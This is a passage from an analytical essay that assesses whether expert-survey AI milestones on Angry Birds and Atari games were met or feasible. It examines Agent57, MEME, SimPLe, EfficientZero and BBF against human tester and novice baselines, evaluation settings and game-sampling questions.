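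Grace noted as a further complication that the competition's own website cited the survey as pressure to do better. A forecast can change what it predicts if the people working on the task read it. Any such effect should have made success more likely here, so it can't excuse the miss. The citation shows that the entrants knew about the challenge, though evidently no large laboratory joined them because of it.

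A serious attempt would probably begin by giving the agent much more practice. Researchers have built a copy of Angry Birds for a companion contest in which programs generate levels, and the organizers used converted versions of several of those levels in the 2017 competition. A lab could run thousands of fast copies and train the agent on millions of generated levels. It could also vary the friction and weight of the blocks, so that the agent learned to adjust to physics it didn't know exactly. Some practice on the real game could then correct for the remaining differences between it and the copy. None of the competition agents described here had nearly as much varied experience.

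General models offer a second approach, although no test of a vision-language model or a coding agent against strong Angry Birds players seems to exist as of October 2026. In the browser-game tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol's main handicap was its delay of about six seconds per response. The delay matters much less in Angry Birds, because the level stands still until the next shot, and five shots would take about half a minute of thinking. The model could also write a simulator, compare the predicted collapse with the real one, and correct its estimates before the next attempt. We can't tell from other browser games how accurate those corrections would be, and IHSEV failed because it wasn't accurate enough.

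On the demonstrated test, the Angry Birds milestone is unmet on both the strict and the loose reading, since no agent is known to have finished first even among conference visitors. On the feasibility test, a top laboratory could probably have met it within a year by mid-2026. The case is stronger than for StarCraft because training takes little compute, the input is a still picture and speed hardly matters. It is much less certain that a lab could have done so by mid-2022, the experts' 90% date. The training methods existed by then, but nobody had shown that they could produce an agent able to handle unfamiliar structures as well as a good human player.

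## Judging "all Atari games"

In March 2020 DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari test set, six years before the date by which the experts gave the milestone an even chance of being met. The milestone is a program that can "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Agent57 meets the conditions about testers and game-specific knowledge fairly well. It is less clear whether 57 games can stand in for "all Atari games", since the console has several hundred.

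### How Agent57 learns

The best earlier agents beat the benchmark on 51 or 52 of the 57 games, but often learned almost nothing on the rest. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) traces these failures to two problems. In some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions before scoring, so random play almost never finds a reward to learn from. In others, the reward comes too late. Skiing gives its whole reward at the end of the run, based on the time taken plus five seconds for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out that missing an early gate made the result worse.

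To deal with rare rewards, Agent57 gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It keeps a memory of the current game, so the reward for revisiting the same place soon disappears. A second measure covers the whole of training and fades slowly. The two combine as

novelty reward = novelty in this game × min(max(novelty in training, 1), 5)

so a situation that is new to the agent's whole history can earn up to five times the usual reward.

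Agent57 learns 32 policies, or ways of choosing actions, at the same time. Each is trained to maximize the game's points plus β times the novelty reward. β ranges from 0, for a policy trained only on points, to 0.3, for the most exploratory one. Each policy also has a discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count. A reward n decision steps away counts for γⁿ of its value. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps (about seven seconds) away counts for 37% of its value, while at γ = 0.9999, a reward 10,000 steps (about eleven minutes) away counts for the same share.

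A bandit algorithm chooses among the policies. At the start of each game, it usually picks the one with the best recent scores, after adding a bonus for policies it has seldom tried. It leaves out older scores because the agent keeps changing. On Skiing, it quickly settled on a long horizon. On Gravitar, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that collected points.

DeepMind also used separate neural networks to estimate future points and future novelty, so that a large novelty reward could not overwhelm the score. It trained the networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on longer stretches of play.

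Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames each, or about 2.6 years of game time per game. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The milestone sets no limit on training, so needing this much play doesn't count against Agent57.

### Grace's argument and Levermore's verdict

Grace argued on 1 April 2020 that the milestone was more likely than not feasible. She divided the question into four parts:

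1. **Testers.** Agent57 had beaten a professional tester on at least 49 games. The source of the other eight human scores was less clear, but she guessed that they met a similar standard.
2. **Knowledge.** The system did not seem to use game-specific knowledge under likely meanings of the phrase, though she said she knew little about the technical details.
3. **All games.** Respondents probably had in mind the Atari 2600 console at most, and researchers had picked most of the 57 games more or less at random. A good lab could therefore probably handle the rest within a year.
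4. **Other problems.** She knew of none, but suggested waiting a few weeks to see whether any came up.

Levermore marked the milestone false in 2023. His post doesn't discuss this verdict, and he left his reasons for individual verdicts to a separate appendix. But he counted only public results, and DeepMind had published results for only 57 games. He and Grace could both be right, since she was judging whether the milestone was feasible and he was judging something close to whether it had been demonstrated.

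### How good was the human?

The human scores come mainly from DeepMind's 2015 work on the deep Q-network. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the scores were averaged. The tester used the same emulator as the program, with the sound off so that both had the same information, and could not pause, save or reload.

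Two hours is enough to learn a game's rules and controls but not to master it. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call these scores a "beginner" baseline and propose using world records instead.

Researchers usually report a human-normalised score:

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 0 means the agent does no better than random play, and 1 means it matches the human tester. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play earns 307.3 points, the tester earned 6,951.6 and Agent57 averaged 63,994.4. Subtracting the random score from the other two gives Agent57 a normalised score of 63,687.1 / 6,644.3 = 9.59, or 959%. Replacing the tester's score with the world record of 290,090 lowers this to 63,687.1 / 289,782.7 = 0.22, or 22%.

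The next table shows the same calculation for four other games, using the scores from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues and the records from Toromanoff and colleagues.

| Game | Random | Tester | Agent57 | World record | Against tester | Against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 541,281 | 454,830 | 12,676% | 119% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 79,716 | 101,800 | 115% | 78% |
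| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 9,352 | 1,219,200 | 197% | 0.8% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | −3,272 | 101% | 93% |

Frostbite matters most for the survey because it is named in the item's note. Agent57 beat even the record there. Its average score was higher than the record on 15 of the 54 games in the set with a listed record. This count slightly understates its skill, because in a few games it came within a hundred points of a record of 999,999, apparently the highest score the game can show.

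Later agents did better against the records than the 2019 agents did. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1% on this scale. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists newer agents, and the best two had medians of about 50%.

Records are an awkward standard, though. They are the best results of many enthusiasts, some from sessions lasting several hours, whereas Agent57's scores are averages over games of at most 30 minutes. Record rules can also be more generous than the tester's conditions. For example, the rules of Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* allow pausing and automatic firing. More importantly, the milestone's standard is professional testers, so a program doesn't have to match the record holders.

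A better objection is that the milestone refers to "testers", while the baseline is largely one tester with two hours of practice. On a strict reading, the testers should be at full strength, and one who had spent weeks on a game would surely score higher. That would make little difference on Frostbite but could reverse the result on Skiing, where Agent57 led by 134 points and its reported spread between training runs was about 608. DeepMind also reported the best average reached at any point in training, which favors the agent. The Skiing result is closer to a tie than a win, and the lead on Private Eye was also much smaller than the spread between runs.

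### Settings that change the score

The conditions researchers choose can make the same game easier or harder for a program. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) proposed a common set of rules, and Toromanoff and colleagues extended them. Agent57 followed only some of these recommendations.

| Setting | Why it matters | What Agent57 did |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A longer game allows more points | Played for up to 30 minutes; the tester had five |
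| Sticky actions (the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action) | Without them, the same inputs always give the same result, so a program can memorize a winning sequence | Did not use them, but waited a random number of steps at the start |
| Life-loss signal | Ending a training game after one lost life helps a program learn to avoid dying | Did not use it |
| Available actions | Offering only the useful ones tells the program something about the game | Chose from all 18 |
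| Emulator state | Reading the console's memory or returning to saved positions avoids part of the task | Learned from screen images and rewards |

The time limit is the clearest mismatch with the tester. In easy games where the agent never dies, a 30-minute limit allows about six times as many points as a five-minute one. Agent57's normalised score was above 614% on about 70% of the games, so it would still beat the tester on those games if that score were divided by six. A sixfold advantage could matter in the other 17 or so games. But some of these, such as Pong and Skiing, end by their own rules well before half an hour, so the extra time doesn't help.

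The other settings can affect scores nearly as much as several years of research. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, an earlier agent, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life-loss signal. Its median score against the records fell 1.59 percentage points, from 4.20% to 2.61%. The gap between Rainbow and the original deep Q-network was 1.8 points when both were trained under the same rules. Because the experiment changed all three settings together, it doesn't isolate the effect of sticky actions. Agent57 already followed the recommended practice on the other two, but even a small loss from sticky actions would put it below the tester on Skiing.

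When Miles Brundage scored his own predictions about Atari, he found some of them hard to resolve because he had not specified how to evaluate the results. The survey item doesn't specify any of these settings either, so a judge has no basis for failing Agent57 for using the ones common at the time.

### From 57 games to all of them

A headline can make the test set sound like every game on the console. Benson, in *Atari king*, reported that AI could now beat "every title" of the Atari 2600, although the article itself gave the number of games as 57.

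The set was meant to be a sample. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes how the environment's creators started with the 381 Atari 2600 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. They kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, had a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They drew 50 of these at random to test their methods, which they had first adjusted on five other games.

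A random draw supports an inference about the games it left out. Suppose an agent would lose to the tester on k of the 123 eligible games. The chance that a random 50 would include none of them is

C(123 − k, 50) / C(123, 50)

where C(n, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 games from n. This gives 59% for one losing game, 21% for three and 4% for six. A perfect record on the 50 games therefore makes six or more losses elsewhere unlikely, but it is quite compatible with two or three. It supports "nearly all" much better than "all".

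Grace counted all 50 randomly drawn games among the 57 in today's test set, but four games that appear to have been in the original draw (Carnival, Elevator Action, Journey Escape and Pooyan) are not in today's set. With 46 random games instead of 50, the chance of missing six losing games rises from 4% to about 6%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The calculation doesn't cover the other 258 games on the list. Grace saw no reason why the selection rules should have made the selected games easier than average, and that seems fair for rules such as excluding adult themes. Games without their own Wikipedia page are probably more obscure rather than more difficult. Games without a single-player mode are different because a program needs an opponent to play them, so its score can't simply be compared with a tester's.

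A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes researchers chose their method without looking at the sample, but by 2020 they had spent about eight years improving agents on these games. Agent57 grew out of an effort to fix particular failures. DeepMind studied possible changes on a "challenging set" of ten games, including Skiing, Solaris and Montezuma's Revenge, and kept the changes that helped. A different random draw would have contained different hard games, and researchers would have improved their agents on those instead.

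Grace thought closing the gap was unlikely to take more than a year. The similarity between Atari games supports her view. Aitchison and colleagues found that results on just five games predict an agent's median score on all 57 to within 10%, and that ten games account for 80% of the variation in log scores across the whole set. An agent that does well on the 57 games should therefore do well on most others.

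But this evidence is about typical games, and whether an agent can play all of them depends on the unusual ones. Before Agent57, R2D2 failed on five of the 57 games and MuZero on six, or about 10%, despite very high median scores. If a tenth of the untested eligible games also posed some unusual difficulty, that would be six or seven games. Agent57's general methods for exploration and long horizons might handle several of these, but it would be surprising if they handled every one on the first attempt.

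There are too few results on games outside the standard 57 to settle the matter. Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow-IQN on 61 games, including five outside the standard set (Air Raid and the four that dropped out). On Air Raid it averaged 12,290 points after 200 million frames, which is 52% of the way from random play to the record and a much higher percentage than it usually reached. On Elevator Action it repeated a loop that gave small rewards, and it never progressed through the game. None of the five games has a tester score, so no agent could have passed or failed the milestone on them.

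### What counts as game-specific knowledge

The phrase "no game-specific knowledge" could rule out several kinds of help:

- rules that a programmer writes for one game, or recordings of people playing it
- settings that a programmer adjusts separately for each game
- signals about lost lives, or a list of only the useful actions
- design choices that researchers made because of results on the test games

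Agent57 avoids the first three. It trained separately on each game, but DeepMind used the same settings every time. The bandit adjusted exploration and planning horizon to each game, but it learned to do so from the agent's own scores, as the milestone requires.

Only the last item is a problem. DeepMind knew that R2D2 could pass the human benchmark on Skiing with a discount factor of 0.9999, and that using this value on every game made training unstable. Agent57 includes this value as one of many options, so knowledge gained from Skiing influenced its design. But a rule against using such knowledge would exclude almost any program whose developers improved it after looking at its results.

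The field's ordinary usage supports the more lenient reading. Machado and colleagues describe the environment's aim as doing well in as many games as possible "without game-specific information", generally from a video stream. The machine learning researchers who answered the survey probably understood the clause similarly, and Agent57 satisfies it on that reading.

Today's general models would have more trouble meeting this clause. A language model was probably trained on rules, reviews and strategy guides for many Atari games, which is game-specific knowledge. If such a model beat testers on hundreds of titles, a judge would have to ask how much it had learned by playing.

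### The same result with less play

DeepMind's next version, MEME, reached the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames each, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). That is about 75 days of game time, compared with 41 years for Agent57. The 200-fold speedup in the title applies to the slowest game. On average, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames than Agent57 to pass the human benchmark.

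The difference is large even on ordinary games. After one billion frames of Alien, Agent57 averaged about 3,100 points, less than half the tester's 7,128, while MEME averaged about 83,700. MEME didn't always match Agent57's final scores within one billion frames. On Beam Rider it scored about 51,900 points, while Agent57 reached about 283,800 after 90 billion frames. But the milestone only requires beating the tester, and MEME's results show that Agent57's clean sweep wasn't a fluke.

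MEME still played about 900 times as long as the tester practised. Agents that train for two hours or less are far from beating the tester on every game, and are relevant to a different survey item.

*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) describes RECODE, a simpler way of rewarding novelty. MEME with RECODE scored above the human level on all eight games that researchers consider hardest to explore, after 10 billion frames and again without sticky actions. A newer record on the same 57 games would make the result more secure, but we still wouldn't know how an agent does on the rest of the console's library.

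No AI system has been shown to meet the milestone if "all Atari games" is read literally. If the phrase means the standard test set, Agent57 met it in March 2020, with a near tie on Skiing, and MEME's results confirmed this in 2022. Agent57's result came before mid-2021, the date by which the experts gave the milestone a 10% chance. The looser reading is reasonable because respondents worked in a field where "Atari" usually meant this benchmark, but it limits "all" to the games that researchers test on.

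The case for feasibility is strong on either reading. The missing human scores would be easy to collect. At two hours of practice and up to 100 minutes of scored play per game, one tester could cover all 381 listed titles in about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, and several testers could share the work. A lab would also have to adapt the emulator to read the score in each new game. MEME is efficient enough to make training on a few hundred games practical, and the lab would have the rest of the year to improve its general method on any games where it fell short. By mid-2026, a top laboratory could very probably have beaten testers on every single-player Atari 2600 game with a meaningful score. The main risk is that one or two obscure games would remain unbeaten, as Skiing nearly did.

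## Judging half of Atari games after twenty minutes of play

No published program is known to have met this milestone, which requires an AI system to outperform novices on half of Atari games after "only 20 minutes of training play time". The closest result is from 2021, when a program called EfficientZero beat the professional tester on 14 of 26 games after playing each for almost two hours. Researchers had chosen those 26 games because existing programs could already learn something from that much play.

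### Twenty minutes in frames

The milestone allows twenty minutes of play, or 18,000 decision steps, but most research on fast learning allows more. The standard test, Atari 100k, gives a program 100,000 decision steps in each of 26 games.

| Budget | Decision steps | Frames | Game time | Multiple of the milestone's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone | 18,000 | 72,000 | 20 minutes | 1 |
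| Atari 100k | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes | 5.6 |
| Original deep Q-network | 50 million | 200 million | About 926 hours | About 2,800 |

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Atari 100k test compares a program with a professional tester who practised for about as long as the program is allowed to play. The milestone allows the program less than a fifth of that time, but compares it with a novice, who should usually be easier to beat.

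### Learning a model of the game

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns only from what happens in the real game. If it can also learn to predict the game, it can practise on its own predictions and needs less real play.

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, introduced both Atari 100k and a program of this kind, SimPLe. It works in a loop:

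1. SimPLe plays the real game for 6,400 steps, at random to begin with, and stores what happened.
2. A neural network trains on the stored play. From the last four frames and an action, it learns to predict the next frame and the reward.
3. SimPLe practises inside this predicted game.
4. It returns to the real game with its improved play and collects another 6,400 steps.

The loop runs 15 times. Small errors accumulate when a network keeps predicting from its own predictions, so SimPLe usually practises for only 50 steps before starting again from a stored situation from real play.

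SimPLe can make good use of rare events. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and random play rarely gets it to the other side. In successful runs, SimPLe's model captured the few crossings that happened, and the program learned to repeat them. But in Atlantis and Battle Zone, the bullets are so small that they tended to vanish from the predicted frames, and the program can't learn to dodge bullets when they are missing from those frames.

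*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a program based on DeepMind's MuZero. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and another predicts how an action will change those numbers, so the program doesn't need to predict whole pictures. Before each move, it uses this learned model to search through possible sequences of actions, spending most of the search on the promising ones.

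MuZero did poorly with two hours of play, with a median human-normalised score of 0.23. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- **Consistency loss.** After each real action, EfficientZero compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the actual next frame, and adjusts its networks to reduce the difference. A reward is a single number and is often zero, while a hidden state has at least several hundred numbers, so each step teaches the model much more.
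- **Total reward over several steps.** In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stays still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the sum of the coming rewards instead of the exact timing of each.
- **Correction of old experience.** Stored play shows what happened when the program was weaker. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards from older play, then searches again with its current skill to estimate what would follow.

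Removing the consistency loss lowered the median score the most, from 1.09 to 0.34. Removing the reward change lowered it to 0.55, and removing the correction lowered it to 0.84.

### Training harder on stored play

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") picks the action with the highest estimated value, as the deep Q-network does, without using a search. Schwarzer and colleagues made BBF learn faster by using a much larger network and training it far more often on stored play.

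The original deep Q-network made one update for every four decision steps. BBF makes eight updates for every step, or 32 times as many. With so many updates, a network can fit its early experience so closely that it stops learning well from later experience. To prevent this, BBF resets its network after every 40,000 updates, replacing the final layers with random values and moving the earlier layers, which process the picture, halfway towards random values. BBF keeps the stored games, which now include better play, so the network relearns quickly.

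After each reset, BBF first adds up the rewards over ten steps, then relies on its own estimate of the rewards after that. Using ten steps is faster but less accurate than using fewer. Over the next 10,000 updates, BBF shortens this to three steps and gives distant rewards more weight. It also trains its network to predict its own internal description of later frames, an idea similar to EfficientZero's consistency loss.

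A textbook-style survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the extra updates and the resets. But in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made BBF's network about five times as large without other changes, and its scores fell. They did better with MeanQ-BBF, which trains five BBF networks and averages their estimates to reduce the effect of any one network's mistakes.

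### Scores after two hours

This table gives human-normalised scores, where 1 equals the professional tester's score. The counts come from comparing each agent's published score on each game with the tester's. The averages for SimPLe, SPR and EfficientZero come from Ye and colleagues. Those for BBF and MeanQ-BBF are calculated from the per-game scores of Feigenbaum and colleagues, who ran both agents with two updates per step instead of eight to save computing time.

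| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above the tester, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 |
| SPR (2021), a forerunner of BBF | 0.70 | 0.42 | 7 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.94 | 1.09 | 14 |
| BBF (2023), rerun in 2026 | 1.97 | 0.73 | 9 |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | 2.00 | 0.76 | 10 |

SimPLe's row slightly overstates its performance because, for each game, Ye and colleagues' score matches that of whichever of two versions did better. The version that Kaiser and colleagues used in their comparisons beat the tester only on Crazy Climber.

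The median is the most useful average for this milestone. An agent beats the human on a game when its normalised score is above 1, so if it does this on more than half of the games, its median must also be above 1. Counting those games is more exact when the number of games is even, because the median is then the average of the two middle scores. An agent that beat the human on exactly 13 of 26 games would satisfy "50%", but its median could be above or below 1.

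EfficientZero narrowly passes both tests. Its two middle scores, 1.02 on Q*bert and 1.16 on Pong, average 1.09. If its Q*bert score had been 3% lower, it would have beaten the tester on exactly half of the games.

The mean is a poor measure of how many games an agent has mastered. EfficientZero scored 14.3 on Breakout, and without that game its mean falls from 1.94 to 1.45. MeanQ-BBF has a higher mean than EfficientZero but beats the tester on four fewer games.

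Researchers now often report an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Schwarzer and colleagues called BBF superhuman because it scored above 1.0, or "human level", on this measure with eight updates per step. BBF could have done so without beating the tester on half of the games, because high scores within the middle half of runs can make up for low ones. In the 2026 tests, MeanQ-BBF had an interquartile mean of 0.96 but beat the tester on only 38% of the games.

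Small differences in the counts may also be luck. MeanQ-BBF averaged 2,497 points on Kangaroo over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3,205 between runs. The tester scored 3,035, so another five runs could easily have turned that loss into a win.

Research since BBF has continued to use the two-hour budget:

- DreamerV3, which practises inside a learned model as SimPLe does, has a median of 0.49 according to *NASDAQ* (2026). That paper's own agent reached 0.34.
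- *From Observations to Events* (2026) tests two newer agents with learned models, EADream and EASimulus, on 400,000 frames per game.
- *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) claims the highest median among the methods it compares, again after 100,000 steps.

Feigenbaum and colleagues also credit EfficientZero V2, from 2024, with strong results. A successor may well beat the tester on more than 14 games, but a higher score after two hours would not show how well the agent plays after twenty minutes.

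### Why 26 games are not enough

Kaiser and colleagues tried SimPLe on 36 games, then kept the 26 on which either SimPLe or an older agent, Rainbow, did better than random play within 100,000 steps. That was sensible for comparing methods, since a game on which every program scores the same as random play doesn't help rank them. But it makes the 26 games a poor sample for judging a milestone about half of all Atari games, because it leaves out games that were hardest for programs to learn quickly. SimPLe didn't beat the tester on any of the ten dropped games.

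Even on the loose reading, in which "Atari games" means the standard set of 57, an agent has to win on 29. EfficientZero won on 14 of the 26 games in Atari 100k, so it would need 15 of the other 31, which include Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing, two of the games on which most agents had failed before Agent57. BBF, as rerun in 2026, would need 20 of those 31. An agent that won on all 26 Atari 100k games would still have only 46% of the full set.

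Some of the missing games may be easier than this suggests, since Kaiser and colleagues chose their games using 2019 programs. They dropped Atlantis, for example, but their Rainbow agent averaged 79,541 points on it after 500,000 steps, far above the tester's 29,028. A newer agent might reach that level sooner. We can't know how many of the 31 games would turn out this way without running the tests.

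### What happens at 18,000 steps

The two-hour scores would be more useful if researchers also published scores from early in training, but they seldom do. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) therefore had to estimate some values from graphs when he tried to check a prediction about faster Atari learning.

The published test closest to the milestone's budget seems to be one by Kaiser and colleagues, who also gave SimPLe 20,000 steps, or about 22 minutes, and called the results "poor". With 50,000 steps, or 56 minutes, SimPLe was already almost as good as with 100,000. They compared these shorter runs with other programs instead of people, so we don't know exactly how many games SimPLe beat the tester on. But it beat the tester on at most two games after 100,000 steps, so it must have been far from beating the tester on half the games after 20,000.

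No comparable scores for EfficientZero or BBF seem to exist, and their two-hour results can't simply be scaled down. A program's early play is close to random, so its first twenty minutes contain few examples of good play, and it may not have reached the later parts of a game. In an extreme case, the Rainbow agent that Kaiser and colleagues tuned did best when it collected 20,000 steps before learning anything, by which time the milestone's allowance would have run out.

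A lab could try to make up for the shorter play time by training the agent more on the data it has. With eight updates per step, BBF makes 800,000 updates in a full Atari 100k run. It would need about 44 updates per step to make as many from 18,000 steps. Schwarzer and colleagues report that an earlier agent with resets, SR-SPR, could use up to 16 updates per step without getting worse. Going well beyond that would be a new experiment, and more updates can't provide information about parts of a game that the agent has never seen.

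### How good is a novice?

Atari research has a standard score for a professional tester but none for a novice. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, lists the reference values for all 26 games, but only for random play and the professional.

There is some data on people who had played very little Frostbite, a game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports the scores of two of its authors, who tried the game in sessions of up to five minutes. The next table compares their scores with the tester's average and the scores of four agents.

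| Player | Practice | Frostbite score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 65 |
| First author | About 5 minutes | 3,520 |
| First author | 10 minutes | 3,510 |
| First author | 15 minutes | 7,810 |
| Second author | About 5 minutes | 4,060 |
| Second author | 10–15 minutes | 4,920 |
| Second author | At most 20 minutes | 6,710 |
| Professional tester | About 2 hours | 4,335 |
| SimPLe | 1 hour 54 minutes | 255 |
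| EfficientZero | 1 hour 51 minutes | 296 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 1 hour 51 minutes | 1,955 |
| BBF, rerun in 2026 | 1 hour 51 minutes | 2,419 |

Both people beat the tester's average within twenty minutes. After nearly two hours, BBF scored about two thirds of what either person had scored after five minutes, and EfficientZero, the best agent overall, had learned almost nothing.

This comparison has several weaknesses. Two people are a very small sample, and they were researchers writing about this game, so they may have known more about it than an ordinary beginner. Their figures come from single sessions, while the tester's is an average of 30. Frostbite also suits people unusually well, because anyone who recognizes a half-built igloo can guess the goal, while a program has to discover it from the score.

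The result still shows that a novice can outscore the professional tester. On most games, an agent that beats the tester probably also beats any novice, but that doesn't necessarily hold on a game like Frostbite, where the tester seems to have got no further with two hours of practice than other people did in fifteen minutes.

On other games, a novice may be much weaker than the tester, which could change the result. If novices were half as good, with a normalised score of 0.5 on every game, BBF's count in the 2026 rerun would rise from 9 games to 15, and MeanQ-BBF's from 10 to 16, which is more than half of the set. EfficientZero would gain only one game, to reach 15, because it tends to do either very well or very badly. Even SimPLe would have 9. These figures are all for agents with two hours of play, but they show that the choice of novice matters about as much as the choice of agent.

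The item doesn't specify how much the novice may practise, so the novice could be someone playing for the first time or someone who has played for twenty minutes. In Frostbite, the first author's score more than doubled over those twenty minutes. Giving the AI and the novice twenty minutes each seems fairest, since the milestone is about learning quickly, but the wording also allows a comparison with complete beginners.

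Collecting the missing scores would not be difficult. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) reports how people learned 90 simple Atari-style games. Each participant played six of them for $3.50 plus a performance bonus of up to $1. The researchers showed every object as a plain colored block, to both people and programs, so that nobody could guess its purpose from its appearance. This milestone wouldn't require disguising the games, because its ban on game-specific knowledge applies to the AI system. A similar paid test on real Atari games, with people who hadn't played them, would give the novice clause a proper standard. Kaiser and colleagues cite a smaller 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues as evidence that people can learn Atari games in minutes.

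### What the clock should count

Agents that learn from little real play also do a lot of other work, and a judge has to decide how much of that work counts toward the twenty minutes.

| Activity | Example | Counts as "training play time"? |
|---|---|---|
| Play in the real game or an emulator | 100,000 steps in Atari 100k | Yes, and play in parallel copies adds up |
| Imagined play in a learned model | SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined steps | No |
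| Repeated training on stored play | BBF's eight updates per step | No |
| Computing time | About six hours on one graphics processor for BBF | No |
| Earlier runs used to choose settings | Rainbow's practice runs on Pong | Not usually, but such runs weaken the result |

Imagined play is the most disputable case. SimPLe practised for about 150 times as many steps in its model as in the real game. At normal speed, those steps would take 281 hours, more than 800 times the allowance, and a skeptic could reasonably count them as practice.

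But imagined play gives a program no new information about the game. SimPLe's model contains only what the program has learned from real frames, and if the model is wrong, SimPLe trains on wrong frames. Every frame from an emulator, by contrast, shows how the game really behaves. A person can also think about a game between attempts without using up playing time. The item limits "play time", so the better reading counts only frames from the game itself. Training again on stored frames is acceptable for the same reason.

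Computing time matters less for this item. BBF computes for six hours, more than three times as long as the play it learned from, and MeanQ-BBF needs about eight times as much computing as BBF with the same number of updates. A respondent may have pictured a machine that plays a game well twenty minutes after starting it, which would rule out long calculations between sessions. The item's wording doesn't require this, though, and a lab could shorten the wait with more processors.

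Tuning is a more serious concern, because researchers count playing time separately for each run but choose an agent's settings after seeing how other runs went. Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow by training five agents on Pong for a million steps with each set of values. If they tried all 96 combinations of the values they list, those agents played about a year of Pong. Schwarzer and colleagues likewise tested BBF's components on the same 26 games they used for its final score.

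Counting all that play would disqualify every agent, and on the lenient reading of "game-specific knowledge", developers' general lessons don't count. Still, settings that suit these 26 games may suit others less well. The cleanest test would fix every setting first, then give the agent one twenty-minute run on each of several games that its developers had never used. The result should be the average over several such runs. SimPLe's best run out of five beat the average human score on six games, but picking the best of five afterwards means using five times as much play.

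### Learning while the game keeps running

In nearly all Atari research, the emulator pauses while the program computes and learns, whereas a novice has to learn as the game runs. The milestone doesn't rule out pausing, but an agent that learned in real time would meet even the strictest reading of "20 minutes".

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing this, built at the AI company Keen Technologies. A small computer runs the game in an emulator and displays it on a five-inch screen. A camera films the screen, and a robot with three motors moves an ordinary Atari joystick. The program reads its reward from markers beside the picture. The setup costs less than $1,000.

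The system takes about 165 milliseconds to display an image, film it and move the joystick, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose the action. That is similar to a human reaction time. The agent chooses 30 actions a second, sends each one as soon as it is ready, and updates its network before the next image arrives. Unlike BBF, it therefore can't do hours of extra training between short periods of play.

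Javed and colleagues ran the agent on six games, four or five times each, for a total of about 145 hours without human help. This shows that a program can learn Atari games through a camera and a joystick while the game keeps running. But an average run lasted five to six hours, at least 14 times the 20 minutes the milestone allows, so the experiment isn't close to a test of the milestone. The researchers also averaged the reward over all of training, including the early mistakes, so their results can't be compared directly with a person's score in a finished game.

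### Could a laboratory have done it by mid-2026?

The milestone is unmet on the demonstrated test, under both the strict and the loose reading. No agent is known to have beaten people of any kind on half of the standard 57 games after twenty minutes of play, and the best two-hour results cover fewer than half of those games.

The feasibility of this milestone is harder to judge than that of the other Atari milestone, because the best agents may learn several times too slowly and nobody has measured the gap. Past progress gives some reason for optimism. With the same two hours of play, the best median score rose from 0.14 in 2019 to 1.09 in 2021. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF needed only about a fifth as much play as SR-SPR to reach an interquartile mean of 1. Another improvement of about that size would let agents match the current two-hour results after twenty minutes of play.

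However, such improvements may be getting harder to find. MeanQ-BBF raised BBF's interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96, a modest gain after three years, and used eight times as much computing. A faster learner would also have to handle the games outside Atari 100k, some of which give no reward in the first twenty minutes of random play.

Large general models can try a game without any training on it. *AtariBench* (2026) compared image-reading models with reinforcement learning agents trained on each game. In 30 seconds of play, the trained agents ranked first on 14 of 16 games. The general models might do better under the milestone's terms, which allow twenty minutes of practice and require them to beat novices instead of specialized programs. But the ban on game-specific knowledge would be as much of a problem for them here as for the other Atari milestone.

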